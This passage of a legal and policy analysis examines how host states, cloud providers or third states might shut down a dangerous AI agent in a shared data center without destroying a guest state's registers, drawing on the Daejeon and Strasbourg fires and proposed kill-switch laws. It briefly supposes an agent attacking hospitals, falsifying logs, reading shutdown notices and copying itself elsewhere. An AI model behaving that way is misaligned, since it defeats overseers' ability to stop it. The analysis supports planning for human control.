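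A commercial AI firm would be more likely to use a virtual hub, where the customer's home state would handle investigation and enforcement. If the building has no immunity, Saudi police may not need an emergency clause to enter it. They could still face the Bahraini problem, in which the host state controls the electricity but a foreign state has jurisdiction over the software.

The simplest solution is for G to agree to the shutdown. The protection belongs to the guest state, so G can let H's technicians in or tell them which servers to unplug. A government that has lost control of its own agent would often have good reason to do this, but it may not believe the evidence, particularly if the accusation comes from a rival and the agent has falsified its logs. If G's administration has broken down, which is the situation tier 3 exists for, there may be nobody to agree. An emergency exception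 like Estonia's would then let H's officials in, but would not clearly let them stop the agent.

Future agreements could deal with this in advance by treating registers and AI systems differently. The Tony Blair Institute already advises governments to classify workloads by sensitivity, and the World Economic Forum recommends isolating sensitive workloads, evaluating AI systems for safety and preparing incident plans. The Forum does not propose a rule on who may stop a guest state's AI system. An agreement could make the registers fully inviolable and place AI systems in a separate hall that the host may disconnect after trying to reach the guest state. The two halls would need separate power and network feeds. Guest states might still refuse, because a host could use the same right to switch off a harmless AI system that runs their public services.

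## What is lost when a data center holding state records goes dark

The treaties and laws regulate who may enter a data center and what they may do there. What a guest state could lose in a shutdown depends on which registers the data center holds, whether anyone is using them, and what copies exist elsewhere.

### What stops without the registers

When a state register goes offline, services that run on other servers are disrupted too, because officials usually consult the register as part of another task. A passport office checks the population register before it issues a passport, and a hospital may use the same register to confirm who a patient is. Without the land register, a notary can't confirm that a seller owns the house or that no bank has a claim on it, so sales stop.

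Some registers can go offline with less harm. A tax office can extend a filing deadline, and a court can postpone most hearings. A pension register could be down for a week without anyone missing a payment, as long as no payments are due that week.

After a fire at South Korea's main government data center in 2025, the country's National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회) proposed limits on how long a government system may be down (recovery time) and how old its restored data may be (recovery point). Under its plan, *AI정부 인프라 거버넌스･혁신 추진방향* (2026), the resident register should return within an hour with no data missing. Epidemic-control systems may take 3 to 12 hours and budget systems 1 to 5 days, and both may lose the last few minutes of entries.

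The recovery point matters because a state can permanently lose part of a register even if it has a backup. Suppose G copies its land register every Sunday and the data center burns down on a Friday. G can restore Sunday's version, but in that version the house Clara bought on Wednesday still belongs to the seller, who could try to sell it again. If only the power had failed, Clara's entry would still be on the disk, and officials could work on paper and type in the backlog later.

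If every copy is gone, G has to work out who owns each plot from notaries' files, mortgage contracts and whatever papers people have kept at home. Some claimants will lie, and in a country like Estonia, where the land register exists only in digital form, there is no paper original to check their claims against.

### The fire in Daejeon

On the evening of 26 September 2025, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a server room at the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon, the National Information Resources Service. Workers were moving the batteries to the basement because the center had recognised them as a fire risk.

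The fire stopped 709 government systems, but only 96 of them were in the room that burned. Staff shut down the whole center between 02:50 and 06:20 the next morning, so most of the outage was precautionary. A host state might order a similar shutdown because of an AI system in the building.

The failures included the main portal for government services, mobile identity cards, cremation bookings and public procurement, according to Asia Business Daily's *'NIRS Fire' Fully Restored After 95 Days... Government to Overhaul Infrastructure*. Officials lost their email and used private messaging apps. Automated reporting of infectious diseases stopped nationwide. Immigration officers typed in some travellers' addresses by hand until 29 September because the address data behind the electronic arrival card was unavailable, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Korea's E-Arrival Card System Fully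 Operational* (2025). They could do this by hand because only the addresses were missing.

Switching the undamaged systems back on took much longer than switching them off. Staff first had to restore the cooling and network equipment and remove dust from the fifth floor. Six days after the fire, only 110 systems were running. The number reached 631 by 31 October, according to Asia Business Daily, and 693 by mid-November. The government moved the last 16 to another center, where they came back on 30 December, 95 days after the fire.

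Poor planning made the delay worse. Financial News' *BAI* (2026) reports that South Korea's state auditors found the center's manual set no recovery times, so staff started with the most damaged rooms instead of the most important systems. Of the 58 systems with the highest priority, 12 took more than three weeks to restore, and ten of those took more than four. The government was restoring its own systems in a data center it ran itself. A state that keeps its data in a commercial data center abroad could wait even longer, unless it had agreed beforehand on when its systems would be restored relative to others.

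Most of the permanent loss was in G-Drive, an online store for civil servants' files that had 125,000 users and held about 858 terabytes. The government had not backed it up because it was "large-capacity, low-performance storage", according to Asia Business Daily's *"We Will Accelerate Recovery"... 858TB of Government Officials' Work Data Lost*. One ministry had reportedly kept all its working files there. An official said final reports were probably safe in a separate approval system, so the loss seems to have been mainly drafts and working papers. The government announced that all 709 systems were back, but the files in G-Drive were not recovered.

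The center estimated the damage at 59.7 billion won, or 107 billion at replacement cost. An analysis that the auditors commissioned, which included social costs, put the total at 351.1 billion won (roughly $260 million). The methods differ, but the gap suggests that people who needed the services bore much of the harm. A guest state that recovered only the price of its servers would likewise be far from fully compensated.

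The fire also shows that keeping outsiders away from servers can be dangerous. Five months earlier, an official had turned down a fire-safety inspection because the server rooms were a security zone, according to The Korea Times' *Subcontracting to unlicensed firms blamed for last year's data center fire* (2026). During the fire, the center asked firefighters not to spray water on the equipment. A guest state that insists on inviolability could make the same mistake, which is a good reason to accept an emergency exception for fires.

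### The fire in Strasbourg

On 10 March 2021, a fire in Strasbourg destroyed one building belonging to the French cloud company OVHcloud and four of the twelve rooms in another. The site was commercial and had customers from many countries. About 3.6 million websites went offline, according to the *Rapport d'enquête sur l'incendie au sein du centre de stockage de données* (2022) by BEA-RI, France's industrial accident investigator.

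Two neighbouring buildings largely escaped the flames but went dark too, because firefighters needed the power off across the site. This was slow even though the company cooperated. A data center is designed to keep running when the grid fails, so BEA-RI explains that making it safe means cutting the grid supply, disabling the generators and discharging the batteries. OVHcloud's staff turned off the backup supplies within half an hour of the firefighters' arrival. The electricity company could not work on the substation beside the burning building because OVHcloud owned it, so it cut the supply remotely from further up the grid at 01:50. Firefighters still found current in the building at 02:14. The site was without power only from 03:28, two and a half hours after they had arrived.

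OVHcloud began restarting the surviving buildings a week later. On 19 March, smoke in a battery room forced the company to cut power to two of them again, and work resumed only on 22 March. By late April it had fully restored 113,000 of about 120,000 affected services, according to OVHcloud's *Laatste informatie ons terrein in Straatsburg* (2021). A guest state with a live service in one of the undamaged buildings would have gone without it for at least a week.

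Netcraft's *3.6 million websites taken offline after fire at OVH datacenters* (2021) lists the websites of Poland's Financial Ombudsman, an Ivorian government body, the Welsh government's Export Hub and Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency among those affected. The British agency soon had its site running again with a host in the United Kingdom. So foreign governments have already lost services because of an emergency in a shared data center abroad, but these were public websites, which are much easier to replace than a land register. The pro-Russian hackers' claim to have deleted Ukrainian registers in Poland would be a closer example if Ukraine confirmed it.

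Some customers' backups burned as well. A French company, France Bati Courtage, had paid OVHcloud for automatic backups, which were stored in the same building as the original server. BTW Media's *The OVHcloud fire showed that data locality is not disaster separation* describes the company's lawsuit, which sought millions of euros. In April 2025 an appeal court in Douai found that OVHcloud had breached the contract by failing to preserve the backup, but it applied the contract's limits on liability and awarded €1,800.48. The court rejected a separate complaint that OVHcloud should have kept the services in geographically separate places.

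A guest state can negotiate better terms than a small firm can. But if its main remedy after a shutdown is a claim against the cloud company, a clause of this kind could make the claim almost worthless.

### The same shutdown in three variants

In the invented case, G's registers are in the same building in H as the AI system that state A wants to stop. The table compares three things that could happen to the building. Isolation means the site has no network connection, or investigators keep it switched off and sealed.

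| What G has in H | Two-day power cut | Three-month isolation | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup, with another copy elsewhere | The copy misses two days of updates | The copy goes out of date, and G makes a new one elsewhere | G still has the original and the other copy |
| Live service, with another copy elsewhere | Services stop until the site restarts | Services stop for several days; recent entries are stuck in H | Services stop for several days; recent entries are lost |
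| Only copy, not in use | No immediate effect if the disks restart | G can't copy the data or run services from it | G loses the registers permanently |

In the backup variant, even destruction of the servers costs G little more than replacing them and copying the data again. This assumes that the other copy is in a different building and that G has checked that it works. The Strasbourg customer wrongly assumed that its copies were in separate buildings.

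G has to decide early whether to switch a live service to the other copy. Switching takes several days, so waiting would be quicker in a two-day power cut, but in a three-month isolation every day of waiting prolongs the outage. G can choose correctly if H says at the start how long the shutdown is likely to last. That estimate may be wrong, since the experience in Daejeon and Strasbourg suggests that a two-day power cut could easily become a much longer outage.

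Several days may also be optimistic. South Korea's health insurer told the strategy committee's task force that it plans for recovery to take three hours with a site kept ready to take over, but four weeks or more with backups that are only stored elsewhere. Few foreign copies are within 50 kilometres of the original site, which the interior ministry said is necessary for the recovery time to approach zero.

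Fast recovery is also expensive. The strategy committee lists 212 billion won for 13 systems that will run at two sites at once, and 94 billion for 121 systems whose data will be copied to a second site. That is about 16 billion won per system compared with less than one billion, although the 13 may also be larger. A poor guest state may well choose only to have its data copied and accept a slower recovery.

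G can move from the first variant to the third in one night. The Tony Blair Institute notes that ballistic missiles targeted Ukrainian government data centers at the start of the war, and Russian strikes in autumn 2026 permanently closed a commercial one in Kyiv. If an enemy destroys G's servers at home and the other copy is in the same city, G would then lose its registers, rather than some hardware, if the building in H were destroyed. An assessment of the risk to G that A made a week earlier would be out of date.

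A foreign copy is kept for this situation, so losing it then would do the most damage. G might also start running public services from the copy, because it has nowhere else to run them. Even a short power cut would then stop those services at once, and destroying the copy would leave G with nothing to restore them from.

### How long it takes to move the data out

If H or A is willing to wait before acting, G can copy its data to another site. The minimum time is the amount of data divided by the speed of the connection. Storage is measured in bytes and network speed in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so

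$$t = \frac{8V}{R}$$

where $V$ is the amount of data in bytes and $R$ is the speed in bits per second. Ten petabytes, roughly the total that Amazon reported for its Ukrainian customers, is $10^{16}$ bytes. At a sustained 100 gigabits per second, copying it takes $8 \times 10^{16} / 10^{11} = 800{,}000$ seconds, or about 9.3 days.

| Data to move | At 10 gigabits per second | At 100 gigabits per second |
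|---|---|---|
| 10 petabytes | 93 days | 9.3 days |
| 858 terabytes (the size of G-Drive) | 7.9 days | 19 hours |
| 10 terabytes (essential registers, assumed) | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |

The last row assumes that G has 10 million people and that its essential registers hold one megabyte, or several hundred pages of plain text, about each person. Scanned deeds and photographs would increase the total, perhaps many times over, but even 100 terabytes would take less than a day at the slower speed.

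A state whose hospitals are under attack might wait two hours, but it will almost certainly not wait nine days, let alone 93. G's chances therefore depend largely on whether it has decided in advance what to save. Estonia has designated ten priority databases. South Korea's plan puts 133 of about 15,900 public systems, less than 1 percent, in the top class.

These times are minimums. At 100 gigabits per second, the storage in H must supply 12.5 gigabytes every second, and the receiving site must write the data just as fast. G must then check the copy and set up the software that makes it usable. If officials are still making entries during the transfer, G must also copy the changes.

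Another drawback of copying over the network is that the AI system may be using the same connection to attack A's hospitals. If G's hall has a separate network feed, H can disconnect the AI hall first and leave G's link open. Otherwise G would have to carry the data out on drives. One 80-terabyte device of the type Amazon sent to Ukraine could hold the essential registers in the example, but 10 petabytes would need 125.

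Either way, G should make the copy before anyone cuts the power, because a technician can't simply pull the right disks out of a public cloud afterward.

### Where encryption helps

If investigators remove disks after a shutdown, encryption keeps the records on them private. But it does not restore a register, and it creates keys that G can lose. BTW Media points out that a surviving encrypted copy may be useless if its keys are available only through the region that failed. G can also lose its keys at home. If a missile hits the ministry that holds the only set, nobody can read the backup abroad, even though it is intact. G therefore needs copies of its keys in more than one place, for instance in embassy safes.

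Encryption helps indirectly against permanent loss. A host can do less harm with a copy it can't read, so G can risk keeping copies in more countries, including some it trusts less. In an emergency, the cloud company could also move the encrypted files to another site for G without being able to read them.

### Whose data is in the building

An acting state may know the AI system's address but not what else the building contains. Netcraft could count the websites that failed in Strasbourg because websites answer requests from anyone on the internet. A backup of a population register does not need to answer such requests, so a similar count would miss it.

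The cloud company knows who its customers are but may not know what they have stored, especially if it is encrypted. The customer may not know where its data is kept. BTW Media observes that only the provider could know where an automatic backup ended up. G might know that its land register is in H without knowing which building it is in.

Even a government running its own data center can miscount the systems that an outage stops. Asia Business Daily's *Number of Systems Affected by NIRS Fire Revised to 709* reports that South Korean officials first said the Daejeon fire had stopped 647 systems, then corrected the figure to 709 almost two weeks later. A foreign intelligence service assessing a commercial site from outside would probably be less accurate.

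An attacker who knows that a data center holds a state register may still be unable to spare it. Moffet and Travers argue in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that a physical attack can't single out particular data in a data center, because the data may be mixed with other customers' data and distributed across networks. This claim seems too strong when a guest state has its own cage or hall, but it fits a public cloud well.

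If A cannot find out which variant it faces, it can compare the worst outcomes. A power cut could stop G's public services for weeks, but the data would normally survive. Destroying the building could permanently erase the record of who G's citizens are and what they own. Unless A has good evidence that another copy exists, that risk is a strong reason to try the power cut first.

Guest states could reduce the uncertainty by telling the host in confidence which buildings hold their registers and whether other copies exist. H could then warn A without giving details. But the list would be valuable to G's enemies. G would also have to update it on the day its data center at home was destroyed, when its officials would be busy with more urgent work.

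## What the host country and the cloud company may switch off

If an acting state suspects that a land register is in the same building as a dangerous AI system, it has good reason to ask the host state or the cloud company to act first. Either can reach the switches without crossing a border and can turn equipment off one hall at a time.

What a host state may lawfully turn off depends on what it has promised the guest state. The Estonia–Luxembourg agreement is the obvious test case, partly because the Red Cross agreement repeats its rule on entry. The Estonia–Luxembourg text, published by the Chambre des Députés in 2017, does not mention AI, and no tribunal appears to have applied it to a shutdown. Lawyers would have to infer what it allows from articles that seem intended mainly to cover creditors, police searches and fires.

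Suppose G has a protected room in H under an agreement with the same wording, and an AI system somewhere in the building is breaking into hospital computers.

### The AI system is in another hall

If the AI system's hall has its own power and network feeds, H's police can enter the hall under ordinary law and have a technician unplug the racks. G has no grounds to object under the agreement, because nobody touches its room.

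The agreement may even require H to act. Under Article 4, the host must take all appropriate measures to protect the premises against "any intrusion or damage". If the AI system began attacking G's servers over the building's network, G could demand that H stop the attack. H might answer that "intrusion" means physical entry, since the article doesn't mention cyberattacks.

The main risk is a mistake, such as a technician opening the wrong breaker and taking down G's registers along with the AI system, or instead of it. H could not call that outage *force majeure*, because the agreement's definition excludes events caused by a party's own error or negligence.

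### The whole site has to go dark

Isolating one hall may be impossible, for example because the halls share switchgear or the agent keeps moving between them. In that case, H has to consider cutting power or the network for the whole building.

The emergency exception does not settle whether H may cut the power from outside. It presumes G's approval only for entry, and an engineer who opens a breaker at the substation does not enter the data center. H must therefore show either that the agreement doesn't forbid the cut or that something else excuses it.

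The closest rule on electricity is Article 2(1), which requires the host to provide the premises "in full working condition". H could read this as a duty that applies only at handover, leaving later outages to the lease. G would answer that it pays rent for a place to run servers, and that the preamble mentions the "successful and effective operation" of the premises. G's reading is more convincing, but a general duty to keep a room working does not necessarily require keeping it powered through every hour of every emergency. In the abstract reproduced on Legal Theory Blog, Rachovitsa lists the functioning of the data center separately from its inviolability, which fits the view that a power cut could breach Article 2 even if the room remains inviolate.

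Article 6(5) is much stricter about the network, since it bans restrictions "of any kind" on the communications of the premises. H could argue that this stops it from reading or filtering G's messages but does not guarantee a working cable, because the same paragraph bans censorship and protects confidentiality, and its examples are storage media such as magnetic tapes and optical disks. G has a good reply in the next paragraph, which deals with a "total or partial interruption of communications". The drafters evidently considered interruptions and provided only for those caused by *force majeure*, which is beyond the parties' control.

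The agreement protects the network link more explicitly than the electricity. This is odd because a network cut, which leaves the servers running and the data intact, usually does less harm to a backup copy than a power cut. H can't get around the link's protection by cutting the power instead, because that also disconnects the link.

A private line from G's room to G's capital might avoid the conflict. H could cut the building's other connections and leave that line open, but would first have to make sure that the AI system could not reach it.

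### Two readings of the emergency exception

H's best argument for a shutdown is that it intrudes less than entry. Officials inside the room could see or damage the things G most wants to protect. If the agreement presumes G's approval for entry when safety is at risk, it would be strange if it forbade opening a breaker outside. If "emergencies" is read broadly, the people in danger need not be in the building.

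Article 4 gives H some further support, because it sets the protection H owes at the level H gives itself. If H's own ministries had servers in the building and H would cut their power too, G could hardly claim better treatment. H could also argue that G would have agreed if anyone had been able to reach it, which is probably true for a short outage that affects only a backup copy. Article 7's ban on misusing the premises adds little to H's case, because G has done nothing wrong.

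G can answer that the drafters wrote an exception for entry but no similar one in the articles on working condition or communications. From G's point of view, a power cut is at least as serious as entry, because a two-day cut could stop it from issuing passports, while a firefighter walking through the room interrupts no public service. The exception also exists partly to protect the servers, as the two ICRC employees said of the same wording in their organisation's agreement, so it would be strange to use it as a reason to turn them off.

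G may also fear that a host could falsely announce an AI emergency and cut the power to put pressure on G during a trade dispute. The Tony Blair Institute notes that when a system hosted abroad fails, it is hard to tell a technical fault from a political act.

G's reading is closer to the text, but arbitrators would probably be reluctant to condemn a host that cut the power for a few hours to stop attacks on hospitals, once narrower steps had failed and G's representative had not answered. They might accept a plea of necessity rather than stretch a rule about entry. In general international law, necessity excuses a state for breaking an obligation when nothing else can stop a grave and imminent peril.

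Under both readings, the emergency no longer justifies keeping the power off in G's room once technicians have unplugged the AI racks. If H kept the building's power off for three weeks so that investigators could work undisturbed, it would need a different legal ground, and the agreement doesn't seem to offer one.

### Officials have to enter the room

H may need to go inside if, for instance, a shared cable runs through G's room or the agent has gained access to G's servers. The emergency exception applies directly here if an AI emergency counts as one of the "other emergencies". An AI emergency does not count on the narrow reading, which covers only physical hazards.

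H would normally ask G's representative first. Article 10(2) obliges Estonia to tell Luxembourg through diplomatic channels who its representative is, so Luxembourg should always have a name. But that person may be hard to reach in the middle of the night. According to AFP's *Estonia to open world's first virtual data embassy* (2017), nobody would work at the site, and it would have no direct link to the Estonian embassy in Brussels, where the ambassador responsible for Luxembourg lived.

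The exception mentions only entry, but it must also let officials act once they are inside. It applies to emergencies that "require immediate protective measures", and it would make little sense if officials could enter but not take those measures. A firefighter must be able to spray a burning rack, even if that ruins equipment the agreement protects. By the same logic, a technician could unplug a cable carrying an attack.

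This permission should end when the danger does, so H would need G's consent to copy disks for an investigation afterwards.

### The AI system runs on the guest's own servers

Suppose G's own agent is attacking the hospitals from inside the protected room, and G refuses to agree to a shutdown. The agreement probably protects the agent as part of G's archives, but H can still cut the room's network connection or power without entering.

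Closing the connection is the best response to the danger because it stops the attack and leaves the registers intact, but Article 6(5) forbids it more plainly than any other step. Nearby paragraphs refer to "official communications", but Article 6(5) uses the words "no communication", so G could argue that the ban covers even hostile traffic.

The ban on misuse in Article 7 helps H much more here than in a shutdown of the whole site. Sending malicious code to foreign hospitals is hardly part of hosting registers. H would restrict only the forbidden use, without searching or seizing any archive. The two governments probably did not mean one article to protect traffic that another prohibits. H's argument is weaker if G has lost control of the agent, but the traffic is just as harmful.

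H's actions would be easier to defend if it first blocked only the traffic to the hospitals, because closing the whole connection could also cut citizens off from any live services that run in the room. Filtering by destination might fail if the agent changes its routes. H could then close the whole connection, with better evidence that it had tried a narrower step first.

### Commercial hosting and the company's own switch

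A guest state that keeps its data in a commercial cloud, as Ukraine appears to do, cannot rely on any of these articles, so H does not have to explain to G why the premises stopped working.

The cloud company may not need an order from H. Standard cloud contracts usually let the company suspend a customer who breaks the terms of use. AWS's customer agreement, for example, has long allowed it to suspend an account immediately after giving notice if the customer's use poses a security risk to others. In a public cloud, the company can stop the customer's virtual machines and block its passwords without interrupting other customers on the same hardware. In a colocation site, the operator can cut power or network access to the customer's cage if the contract permits.

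Microsoft switched off services to part of Israel's military in September 2025. On 6 August, The Guardian had reported that an Israeli military unit was using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of phone calls obtained through mass surveillance of civilians in Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later, Microsoft (2025) announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling and said its standard terms prohibited such use.

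Microsoft cut off services to a unit in Israel's defence ministry on 25 September, according to Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025). In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees that it had disabled "specified" subscriptions, including cloud storage and AI services. The evidence included the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and Amnesty International notes that, by the company's own account, it still supplied other products to the same ministry.

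So a company can switch off some of one state customer's services in a third country's data center and leave the rest running. The company reported no outage for other customers, and Smith mentions no order from the Dutch or any other government. If a guest state ran its registers and an AI agent under separate subscriptions, a company could in principle disable only the agent.

The process can also be slow. In this case, seven weeks passed between the newspaper report and the cut-off. Because of its privacy commitments, Microsoft did not look at the customer's data and worked from financial statements, internal documents and staff messages. Smith acknowledged that The Guardian had sources with information the company could not get. An AI agent breaking into hospitals leaves more visible traces, such as attack traffic from a known address, so a company could decide faster, though it would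 still have to work out which account the traffic came from.

The customer also had time to move its data. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* quotes The Guardian's report that the unit appeared to move the data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS, and neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment. Seven weeks would be ample time for G to move its registers out, but an AI agent might use the same time to copy itself elsewhere.

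The same power is a threat to a guest state. Microsoft decided by itself, under its own terms, what a government could keep running on its servers. Few people would object to a ban on mass surveillance of civilians, but a ministry that keeps its land register in a commercial cloud should know that the cloud company can make the same kind of decision about it. A host state's promise of inviolability would not obviously prevent this, because such promises bind the host's officials.

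### What governments may order

If the company refuses or can't decide, the host state needs a legal power to order a shutdown. The powers available in 2026 mostly cover either the AI firm or general emergencies, and they are poorly suited to a shared data center.

The European Union's AI Act treats AI systems as products. If a national authority finds that a risky system breaks the Act's rules, it can order the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system within at most 15 working days. A recall can include disabling a system already in use. But "operator" means firms such as the AI system's provider, deployer or distributor, not a company that only rents out data center space. The order would therefore go to the firm that has stopped answering, and a member state would have to use its own criminal or emergency law to reach the machines.

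The June 2026 US order to Anthropic relied on export controls, which govern who may use a technology. An older law, Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, lets the president close physical facilities for wire communication after proclaiming a state or threat of war. Lawyers could dispute whether a data center is such a facility, and a president might hesitate to proclaim a threat of war over a private firm's runaway software.

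Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, Britain's general emergency law, ministers can make temporary regulations, including ones that requisition or destroy property, when an event threatens serious damage in the United Kingdom and existing laws are not enough. If Britain were H and all the hospitals under attack were in A, it would be hard to show a threat of serious damage in the United Kingdom.

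British politicians have also proposed a power designed for AI. Alex Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would let ministers order the shutdown of data centers or of the AI systems in them. ControlAI, which campaigns for such powers, says in *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* that it worked with Sobel on the text and that more than ten MPs from several parties support it. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment by 3 June 2026.

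To issue an order under the clause, a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had caused or contributed to a compromise of relevant computer systems, and that the compromise posed a "catastrophic risk". Such risks include large-scale disruption of essential services and severe, large-scale harm to human life. Data center operators would have to install the equipment needed to comply, keep a secure channel to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. The minister would have to report the reasons for an order to Parliament within seven days of issuing it.

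The wording may not cover a firm that runs an AI agent for itself on rented servers, though it seems to have been written for that case. It applies only to AI systems that somebody has made available to many people in the United Kingdom or to operators of essential services, and such a firm has arguably not made its agent available to anyone.

The clause barely addresses other customers in the building. It does not require the minister to try switching off the AI system before shutting down the whole data center. If officials intervene because an operator has disobeyed or may be about to, the operator has a right to written notice and may ask the High Court for relief, including compensation. The clause gives no such rights to a guest state whose registers are held in the same data center.

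The rules on restarting could hurt a guest state even more. Before a data center may resume operations, the operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. This requirement makes sense for the AI hall, but if it applied to the whole site, G's live services could stay offline for weeks after the danger had passed.

The British government has moved more cautiously. *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* (Townsend, 2026) describes late amendments that would let ministers restrict risky technology providers. In early September, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reported that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threaten national security. That month Lord Clement-Jones proposed emergency shutdown powers in the House of Lords as a "vital safety net",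 according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

On 12 October, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan (2026) promised a specialist team for major incidents involving AI agents. A week later the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment aims to find out how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Elle Smith's critical opinion piece, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), says the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and punish those that refuse. She argues that it could cover a foreign developer because a British data center uses the developer's model. Neither account mentions a power to switch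 off a data center.

A treaty with a guest state would not automatically limit such powers. British courts apply an act of Parliament even if it conflicts with a treaty, so an order could be valid at home and still breach Britain's treaty with G. Luxembourg's courts give approved treaties priority over ordinary legislation, so Estonia would have a better chance of challenging an order there, though getting to court before the power goes off would still be difficult.

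### Terms that could settle the matter in advance

G and H could avoid most of these arguments by agreeing on a shutdown procedure when they negotiate the hosting. Some of the terms they would need already exist in treaties or policy proposals, but nobody seems to have written them for an AI emergency that threatens a guest state's data. The last column of the table is therefore inferred from the four situations above.

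| Term | What exists or what somebody has proposed | What an AI shutdown would need in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Named contact | Estonia must name a representative; the Tony Blair Institute recommends points of contact and escalation pathways | A duty officer, available at all hours, who may consent to a shutdown, and a deputy outside G |
| Notice and evacuation time | No specific proposal | A fixed period for a last copy, which H may shorten if lives are at risk |
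| Defined AI emergency | Sobel's clause, for British law only | A definition that covers harm in other countries and says who decides |
| No AI in protected space | The institute advises hosts to limit the kinds of foreign systems they accept | An explicit ban, or a separate hall that H may disconnect |
| Second copy elsewhere | The institute recommends spreading systems across countries and providers | A duty to keep a tested copy outside H and to confirm this to H in confidence |

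Notice is the hardest term to get right. G needs only a few hours' notice to copy its essential registers if it has prepared well, but an AI system that had broken into G's email might read the notice and move before H acted. The secure channel in Sobel's clause would help if it also connected H with G.

The effect of a ban on AI in the protected room depends largely on how it defines AI. Sobel's clause defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A tax register may well include a program that flags suspicious returns, and this definition would cover it. A ban would work better if it named what makes a system dangerous to neighbours, such as the ability to act on outside networks without a person's approval. Even then, host states that want to sell AI computing to foreign governments would probably prefer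 the separate hall.

The duty to keep a second copy reduces the harm most, because it prevents the data in H from becoming the only copy. But it costs G money, and a state at war may be unable to comply. The agreement could therefore require G to tell H as soon as the data in H becomes the only copy.

The two governments should also agree whose systems restart first. If G's hall has separate feeds and investigators have confirmed that the agent never reached it, G's registers could restart while the AI hall stays off. No published proposal includes such an agreement, but the slow recoveries in Daejeon and Strasbourg suggest it could save a guest state weeks of downtime.

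Estonia and Luxembourg could add such terms by amending their agreement, which Article 9 allows by mutual written consent. An amendment takes effect thirty days after both countries have confirmed that they have met their constitutional requirements. Practical details, such as separate power feeds and a telephone number for emergencies, could go into the lease, which the two countries' technical authorities negotiate.

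## What another country may do without the host's consent

H may refuse to switch anything off, or may try and fail. State A, whose hospitals and electricity companies the AI system is attacking, could then disable the system remotely or bomb the data center. Either operation would start a legal dispute between A and H, even if the AI firm were the only customer there. G's registers weaken A's legal position if they give G its own claim or take away an excuse A could otherwise use.

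### A treaty that A never signed

A treaty binds only the states that have joined it. If G has an agreement with H like Estonia's with Luxembourg, A is not a party to it, so the articles that make the room inviolable do not apply to A's cyber forces. Austria took this view of data-embassy agreements in a position paper of April 2024, which the Cyber Law Toolkit quotes. A law like Bahrain's gives G even less protection against A, because it is only domestic law.

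The best and worst protected data have nearly the same protection against another country that acts without the host's consent. Estonia's room in Luxembourg has far stronger protection against the host state than a Ukrainian register in a commercial cloud, but both depend on general international law for protection against other countries.

The agreement can still affect A indirectly. H has promised G to take all appropriate measures against intrusion and damage, so H would probably breach that promise if it learned of A's plan and did nothing. A public treaty also makes it harder for A to claim it didn't know that H held G's records, though A might still not know which building they were in.

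### Whether diplomatic law protects stored data against A

A has almost certainly joined the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations, so G could try to rely on that instead. Most of the Convention's duties fall on the state that receives the embassy, but Article 40(3) requires third states to protect "official correspondence and other official communications in transit".

Moulin, in *The rules disconnected from territorial integrity*, reads this to mean that a third state may not spy on diplomatic data while it is moving, but that the Convention does not stop it from spying on data stored on a computer. On that reading, diplomatic law would not protect a register on a disk in H from A, even if the register counted as an embassy's archive.

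Rachovitsa seems to go further. In the abstract on Legal Theory Blog, she connects third states' obligations under diplomatic law, the law of war and the principle of sovereignty to both physical and cyber interference with Estonia's data center.

The Convention's wording gives some support to a wider duty. Article 22 bars the receiving state's agents from entering an embassy, but Article 24 doesn't specify whom it binds. It makes the archives inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be", which could mean against everyone. Moulin's side can answer that Article 40(3) would have been largely unnecessary if Article 24 already bound every state. G could reply that Article 40(3) was meant for diplomatic bags and telegrams crossing a third state's own territory, so its omission of stored files doesn't give states permission to interfere with them.

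State practice does not settle the question either. The Tallinn Manual observes that states often spy on each other's diplomatic archives, but that the victims regularly condemn it and the spying governments offer no legal defence. It also reports that its experts could not agree whether third states must respect archives stored on private servers.

Even if G won this argument, few registers would benefit. A land register that a ministry controls is not an embassy's archive under the test the UK Supreme Court applied in 2018. The dispute matters mainly for a backup whose keys G's embassy holds. The rule on data in transit does little to protect live services, because a notary's query to the land register is hard to describe as diplomatic correspondence.

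### Sovereignty when the servers are in another country

G's better argument is that A violated its sovereignty. Sovereignty is, roughly, a state's exclusive authority over its territory and its government. Governments disagree about whether it is a separate rule of law that a remote cyber operation can breach. By 2024, 27 states had published their own views and the 55 members of the African Union had published a joint one (Kułaga 2024, *Mapping the Position of States on the Application of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*). *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki 2026) sorts these views into three camps.

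France and the African Union are the leading supporters of the strictest view, which Kurosaki calls "pure sovereignty". On this view, a state acts unlawfully whenever it accesses computers on another state's territory without authorisation, whatever the effects. H therefore has a clear claim against A as soon as A's operators log in, but the view gives G little support because the computers are on H's territory.

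The Tallinn Manual and most Western governments judge an operation by its effects. In their view, it violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage, stops equipment from working or interferes with "inherently governmental functions", meaning tasks that only a state can perform. Japan shares this view, and its active cyberdefence framework authorises "remote access and neutralization measures" of the kind A might use. The governmental functions test is the most useful for G, since issuing passports and registering land are state functions.

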